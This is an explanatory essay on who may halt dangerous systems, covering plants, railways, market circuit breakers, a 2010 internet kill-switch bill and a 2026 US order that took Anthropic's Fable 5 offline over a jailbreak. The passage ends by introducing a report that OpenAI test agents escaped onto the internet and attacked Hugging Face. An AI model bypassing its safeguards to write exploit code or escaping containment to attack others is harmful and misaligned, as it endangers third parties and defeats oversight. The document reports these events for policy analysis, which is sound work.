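# Oversight layers above networked AI systems, and the power to halt them

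## Stopping powers before AI

In 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the speed of the whole train. Lawmakers have since kept deciding who may stop a running system, mostly after accidents. Their arrangements for chemical plants, railways, automated stock trading and the internet are useful comparisons for the problem of halting networked AI systems. These are AI models and agents that act on or through one another, often under different owners. An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act through tools, accounts and other software.

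### Chemical plants

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is under pressure, hot or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to that state can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the operator wanted to prevent, so shutdown has to follow a fixed order. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) calls this the sequenced shutdown.

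Engineers design a plant's shutdown sequence in advance and back it with several layers of protection. An alarm first prompts an operator to act. If that fails, a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves, brings the plant to a defined safe state once pressure or some other measured quantity crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment are the last layers. In the common fail-safe design, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards the safe state, so a broken wire causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of preventing a necessary one.

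The authority to start the shutdown sequence belongs to people who know it. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers who see the danger can only refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* in 1980. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California began requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

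The authority and equipment to halt a process do not help if nobody interprets the warning correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room before dawn. The staff attributed them to condensate collecting in the vent piping, a familiar nuisance. The cause was actually liquid methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers.

The automatic layer is also vulnerable because it runs on software. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. It was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to an account that the security firm FireEye published that December, the intruders reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety system and loaded their code from there. By mistake, they caused a consistency check between the controllers'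 redundant processors to fail, which put the controllers into their safe state and shut down the plant. Staff discovered the intrusion only because of this shutdown.

FireEye also reported that an attacker in that position could have shut the plant down at will, costing the owner money, or altered the controllers to ignore a dangerous condition and then used the ordinary control system to create one. Whoever captures a halting mechanism can therefore cause a wrongful halt or prevent a necessary one. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware, though no court has ruled on who wrote it. The same danger applies to an outer layer of AI oversight, meaning institutions or technical controls that sit outside an AI system and can constrain it without its cooperation. The attack gives designers of such a layer a strong argument for keeping the halting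 path on separate equipment from the system it guards, with separate passwords and digital keys.

### How far a regulator may go alone

Public authorities can also stop a plant, and their powers vary widely. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close any part of a plant, but may inform the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor petition a federal district court for an order. Even the court has to let the operation wind down "in a safe and orderly manner", so it may not send away the people needed for that.

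Under the Clean Air Act, the first step is also a lawsuit. If a suit is not practicable, the Environmental Protection Agency may issue an order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to sixty days. The EU's Seveso Directive, named after the Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976, gives member states no discretion. They must prohibit the use of an establishment whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

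These laws differ in what happens while the authorities decide. Under the workplace statute, the danger continues until a judge acts. Under the Clean Air Act, the halt can come before a judge acts, but it expires. Under Seveso, a government breaks the law if it leaves a seriously deficient plant running.

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in acting alone and have the most developed rules on restarting. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March. The American order took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause, although it let aircraft already in the air complete their flights. The order set no date for the fleet's return. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed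 "before further flight".

A halt with weaker evidence behind it fared worse. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the moratorium, objecting that the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a similar one. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction had covered only the first order. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs along the Gulf Coast. It is difficult to separate job losses caused by the moratorium from those caused by the oil spill, but a broad halt clearly can do lasting damage to people who had no part in the original failure.

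The aviation agency based its halt on two crashes of one aircraft type, while the Interior Department drew a conclusion about an entire industry from one failed rig. An authority that wants to halt every deployment of an AI model because one customer's agent misbehaved would be closer to the Interior Department's position, unless it could show that the fault lay in the model.

### Railways

A chemical plant usually has one operator and a fence around it, while trains share track, signals and control rooms. Signals let only one train at a time onto each stretch of line, so stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, and a stop that nobody reports can cause a collision.

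Victorian railways used explosive detonators to stop trains approaching an obstruction. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a train that had stopped on the line had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. On the way he clipped detonators to the rail at a quarter of a mile, half a mile and three-quarters of a mile. A driver whose wheels set one off had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen carried detonators on duty, so anyone likely to be near an obstruction could warn the next train.

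As trains grew faster, guards could no longer walk far enough, so crews switched to telephones and radio. They also got a simpler device, a wire that clips across both rails. When the wire is in place, the signalling system registers the section as occupied and turns the protecting signals to danger without anyone having to decide.

The passenger alarm has also changed. A British act of 1868 required only a means of communicating with the crew. By 1933 the alarm handle carried the words "to stop train pull handle". On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to the next station and let people off there. Each person's authority depends on what they know. A passenger may see the smoke, the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel, and the controller knows what is coming up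 behind it.

A passenger alarm depends on somebody answering it. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke from a motor fault filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Ten years later, at Clapham Common, around 100 passengers got themselves out of another smoky train. The equipment had worked as designed in both cases, but the passengers had no sign that their warning had reached a person who could act on it.

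Railways keep the alarm handle within everyone's reach and punish misuse afterwards, which means tolerating a fair amount of it. The 1933 handle carried a notice of a £5 penalty for improper use, and pulling the alarm without reasonable cause is still an offence. Greater Anglia, an English operator, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster shows how shutting down one part of a system can make the whole system unsafe. On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers, as railway instructions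 directed. These steps were correct for the locomotive, but they caused the train's air brakes to lose pressure. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll, and the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. Canadian and American regulators responded with emergency orders on how crews must secure a train once it has stopped.

### Automated stock trading

Stock markets are like railways in that one firm's stop affects everyone it deals with, but in markets the harm can occur within seconds. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day.

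The current version compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close. There are three thresholds:

| Fall in the index | Effect on US stock trading |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | A fifteen-minute halt, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 percent | A further fifteen-minute halt, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20 percent | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

Stock market circuit breakers halt trading automatically, without an official's judgment. Everyone knows the triggers in advance, and after a fall of 7 or 13 percent, trading resumes when a fixed period ends. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far from its recent average.

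A fall in an index does not show which firm's program has gone wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission addressed this problem in November 2010 with its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Some brokers had been letting clients' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checks. The rule requires a broker with market access to keep controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule thus places the halt at the gateway through which every order has to pass and makes one firm answerable for it.

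Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, was subject to that rule when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the commission's order of October 2013, a Knight technician installing new order-routing software on eight servers missed one of them. The new software reused an old flag that still activated Power Peg on that server, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order had been filled. But Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares in 2005 and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

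The faulty server sent out millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, producing four million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, the engineers misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers started running Power Peg too. The firm had limits on its accounts but had not connected them to anything that would block further orders. It paid $12 million in the commission's first case under the rule, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

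The market-wide breakers did not help Knight, because the index never fell by anything near 7 percent. Knight had the authority to stop its own trading, since it owned every server involved, but its staff could not tell what to switch off, and their first attempt at a halt made matters worse. An operator of many AI agents could easily face the same problem, with full rights over its own machines but no quick way to find the faulty one.

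The evidence on whether market-wide halts calm trading is mixed. Supporters argue that a pause gives people time to find buyers, check for errors and meet demands for cash. But halts may also create what economists call a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being caught in it, and their selling brings it on. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this effect in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a fuller model with a similar result, in which a circuit breaker narrows the day's price range but raises volatility and makes the market more likely to hit the threshold.

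On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for fifteen minutes if the market fell 5 percent and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. The market hit both thresholds that afternoon, the second within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it hit both again less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

American experience suggests the opposite. The 7 percent breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, and the market did not fall 13 percent on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. But the group was judging its own industry's safeguards, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without a breaker. Research on pauses in single stocks is mixed. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), using Nasdaq data, found that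 prices incorporated information during a pause but that volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards.

The spacing of the thresholds probably explains part of the difference. In China only two percentage points separated the pause from the close, so anyone still holding shares at the reopening had good reason to sell at once. The American gap is six points. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two markets differ in many other respects, including the share of small investors.

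### The "internet kill switch" bill

On 10 June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The press soon called it the "internet kill switch" bill, and "kill switch" appeared again in July 2026 in the title of the AI Kill Switch Act.

The president already had something close to a kill switch under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets him close "any facility or station for wire communication" once he proclaims a state or threat of war. He can keep using the power for six months after the threat has passed. The bill's sponsors complained that this power was too blunt. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in its report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), that a president could perhaps shut down a whole network,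 but that it was unclear whether he could order something smaller, such as blocking one malicious signature, or give any order at all to an electricity company.

The version that the U.S. Senate (2010) placed on its calendar that December would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency. The director of a new centre in the Department of Homeland Security would then issue emergency measures, and the owners of "covered critical infrastructure" would have to comply immediately. An owner could propose a different measure but would have to obey the original until the director approved the substitute. The measures would have to be the "least disruptive means feasible". The government could not take control of the infrastructure or use the emergency to widen surveillance, and the president would have to notify Congress beforehand or, if he could not, as soon as possible.

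On paper, only a system whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe could qualify. The department measured catastrophe by some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion in first-year economic damage, evacuations lasting over a month, and severe harm to national security.

Measures lapsed after 30 days unless the director justified them in writing and the president reaffirmed the emergency. Such renewals could extend them to a total of 120 days. After that, Congress had to pass a joint resolution, which could add at most another 120 days. The bill set out an accelerated procedure for passing it.

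Civil-liberties groups objected more to what an order might contain than to the time limits. In a letter to the sponsors, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2010) praised several of these restrictions, some of which the sponsors had added after introducing the bill. But it pointed out that the text never specified which actions the government could compel. Owners could appeal against a designation within the department but not to a federal court. The government could not restrict traffic that merely passed through covered infrastructure unless the director determined that no other measure would work, and the Center took this exception to imply some authority to shut down or limit internet traffic. The American Civil Liberties Union and allied groups asked that any measure affecting speech pass the strictest constitutional test, under which the government must show a compelling interest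 and use the least restrictive means.

Lieberman did not help his case on CNN on 20 June, when he said that China's government could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and added, "We need to have that here, too." Three days later the sponsors published a rebuttal, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). They argued that the bill would make a president "far less likely" to use Section 706 because it would give him a more precise instrument. They also said that the bill covered only particular systems and assets, not whole companies or the entire internet.

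The bill's text supports the sponsors' argument about scale, since nothing in it resembled a single switch for the whole internet. But it also supports the critics' argument about review, because the official who issued the measures would also have decided whether the exception for passing traffic applied, and no provision required a judge to review that decision beforehand. The claim about Section 706 was a forecast of how presidents would behave, since the sponsors themselves said the older power would stay in place.

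The committee approved the bill unanimously on 24 June, as Prince reported in *Controversial Cyber-Bill Passes Senate Homeland Security Committee* (2010). According to Government Technology's *Proposed Bill Would Give President Emergency Cyber-Superpowers*, a draft circulating in Congress in September could have required companies to shut down temporarily and set the limit without congressional approval at 90 days. The committee did not file its report until 15 December, and the session ended shortly afterwards without a vote in either chamber. Without a vote, it is hard to tell how much the bill's failure was due to the kill-switch charge and how much to lack of time.

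Egypt's government used an internet kill switch on the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. It cut off the country's main internet providers and its mobile phone networks. The providers withdrew the routing announcements that other networks use to reach Egyptian addresses, and almost all traffic stopped within hours. Service returned on 2 February. The government published no evidence for the order, nobody outside the government reviewed it, and the government alone decided when to restore service. The protests continued despite the shutdown, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

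Egypt could shut down internet access quickly because four providers carried nearly all of its traffic. The Federal Communications Commission estimated that the United States had more than 7,800 internet providers in 2011, so a comparable order there would have required thousands of firms to cooperate. Concentration makes both a halt and its abuse feasible. The market for the most capable AI models looks more like Egypt's internet market, because only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train them.

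The American sponsors anticipated the comparison with Egypt and condemned its shutdown within days. In February 2011 they introduced a successor bill, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It provided that no federal official had authority to shut down the internet, and it gave owners the court review of designations that the Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for. Congress did not pass that bill either, and Section 706 remained in force.

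## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Perez notes that Congress has not passed any law on halting AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead used export controls, the rules on what goods and technology American companies may send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers within hours. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the shutdown at eighteen days.

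### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic considers it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that appear to involve help with a cyberattack. The company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

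Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also maintains that officials explicitly approved Fable's release. But relations were already tense. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked this access without needing the threat.

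On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) for Anthropic's new model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

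Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without elaborating, and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree on whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company had declined either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. Digital Today, citing Politico, also reported that Anthropic turned down a request to take the model down voluntarily. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be largely true. Officials may have felt they had been asking all day, while Anthropic may still not have known exactly what it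 was supposed to fix.

### How a ban on foreign users became a halt for everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

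Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also applied to foreigners in the United States. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running. It could do so within hours because customers used Fable over the internet and had no copies of it. The same order would do little to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

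The reach of the halt thus depended on what Anthropic knew about its customers. A developer with verified citizenship records could have kept serving Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would narrow the effect of a similar order in the future, but people would have to prove their citizenship to use a capable model.

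A nationality ban was also an odd response to a jailbreak, which American criminals can use as easily as foreign ones. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, and the worldwide shutdown gave them roughly that, even though the order's text covered only foreigners. It is unclear whether they expected this result, though a White House official told Axios, "We never wanted this to happen."

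### The dispute over the evidence

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". But Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could identify them without any bypass.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The earlier statement had not mentioned the code. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

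Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not wholly independent. Stronger support comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

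If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable was taken offline. The government's better argument is that Fable's safeguards might have been holding back other capabilities. Anthropic itself said the underlying model was exceptionally good at attacking software, so a small gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

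That argument needs evidence that someone could widen the gap, and the government published none. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It also conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, since no developer can yet make a model fully resistant. That risk supports watching Fable closely, but it is a weak reason for a recall because it applies to every other model too. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, but the officials in this case acted on a demonstration, without any known attack.

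Some people who favour a strong halting power found the evidence inadequate. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the White House must be able to demand a takedown and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, but after seeing what Amazon had done, he concluded that there had been no jailbreak. These views are consistent, because a company may do well to comply for a few days while officials check a claim that later turns out to be wrong.

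### The legal basis

Bloomberg published Lutnick's directive on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the two provisions he cited, although Perez describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The bureau, which administers export controls, had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China.

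One of the provisions, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports for military-intelligence purposes in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that statute's interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

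The law professor Alan Rozenshtein published the first detailed legal analysis, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. He considered the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts murky. He wrote that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Its authority to do so depended on what exactly Anthropic would be exporting, and he considered three possibilities.

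The simplest candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would reach only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault that worried the government.

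The model's answers could also count as the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and those items include software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such software might therefore count as technology. To justify banning all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

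The broadest theory, which Rozenshtein doubted, treats any foreign use of the running model as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, and in January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to remote access.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology itself. Someone who sends Fable a question sees only the reply. The government might respond that foreign laboratories can use a model's replies to train their own, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has complained about. But the essay notes that the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though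 a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

The Harvard Law Review essay also disputes Rozenshtein's theory about answers. Lutnick restricted the two models by name and did not mention particular answers or any controlled item they might help someone build. The essay's reading is better supported here because it is based on the letter itself, while Rozenshtein had to infer the government's reasoning from Anthropic's description. Their disagreement is limited, though, since the essay calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain, and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to replace such improvisation with proper standards and a defined process.

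On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to vacate.

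Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order before it went out and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but none of them has to approve an "is informed" notice, so a request to export gets more review than an order that shuts off a product.

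Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not published a technical evaluation that would let outsiders compare his account with Anthropic's.

### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, ten days before the directive. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework, and does not authorise the Commerce Department to halt anything. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models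 qualified, with the help of classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

The agencies had sixty days to design this framework, so their deadline fell in August. Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But section 5(a) leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still use whatever power it already had under export law.

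Administration officials nevertheless told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, though it is hard to see how a company could violate a voluntary framework that was still unfinished. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. When a congressman raised this problem in July, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's pathway.

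That reply makes the framework much less voluntary. The day after the shutdown, a person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". But a normal licensing regime has published criteria and a route of appeal.

Anthropic did not object to halting powers in principle. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, and had asked for protection against political favouritism. In its statement on the shutdown, the company called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

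The worry about favouritism was plausible. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the controls, but without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether this is true.

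### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Those who had built products on it, like Legion, lost access without warning and could not know when it would return. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on Fable's expected return, called the blackout unprecedented and "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Most could presumably switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's after reworking and retesting their products.

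Cyber-defenders had a more serious complaint, because the order also took away Mythos 5, which Anthropic had supplied to find flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies. These reports are evidence that the order harmed defenders, but none estimates the lost revenue or the number of vulnerabilities that went unrepaired.

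### The restart

Lutnick's letter of 12 June set no conditions for lifting the controls. The four members of Congress asked him what criteria he would use, how long the decision would take and who would make it. They wanted an answer by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, while Fable remained under the ban. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

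The model with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense if a list of vetted users can partly replace a classifier. It also suggests that the department could have attached such a list to the original order and let approved defenders keep their access throughout.

For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. One lasting drawback is that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic is right that the original behaviour was ordinary defensive work, users get very little extra safety in exchange for these false alarms.

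Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. It is unknown how much each promise mattered to the decision. The Federal Aviation Administration published a list of required corrections for the 737 MAX, but nobody published one for Fable, so another developer cannot tell from this case what it would have to do to get a model back online.

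The two sides had also lacked an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

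According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do the same things, so the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A common scale would have given officials and Anthropic something more definite to argue about on 12 June. However, the scale would be used to judge the same companies that are drafting it, and the proposal sets no score at which a government should step in.

Three weeks after Fable's return, Rasser blamed the episode on the lack of a trusted way to evaluate models and the lack of proportionate remedies for the problems evaluators find. The government was left with emergency export controls and private pressure.

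### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy privately asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

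OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around twenty partners, with the government approving each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users could get access. It was unclear how the administration chose which customers to approve.

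No export-control order backed the request. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI was negotiating while a competitor's flagship model was still offline, and it must have known what might happen if it refused.

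OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber-defenders. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House then cleared the launch, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

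Holding back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks did much less damage than withdrawing Fable for eighteen days, because few customers had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Testing before release also gave the government's experts time to examine the model and question its developers. But the arrangement was informal, so a business that the government kept off OpenAI's list had no order to challenge, while Legion could at least ask a judge to vacate the order against Fable.

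## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, agents in the company's internal tests had already found a way onto the internet. Over the following weekend, several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 95 percent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a government review of models awaiting release would not have covered that model.

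Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and its own response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. It was written on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

### How a test turned into an attack

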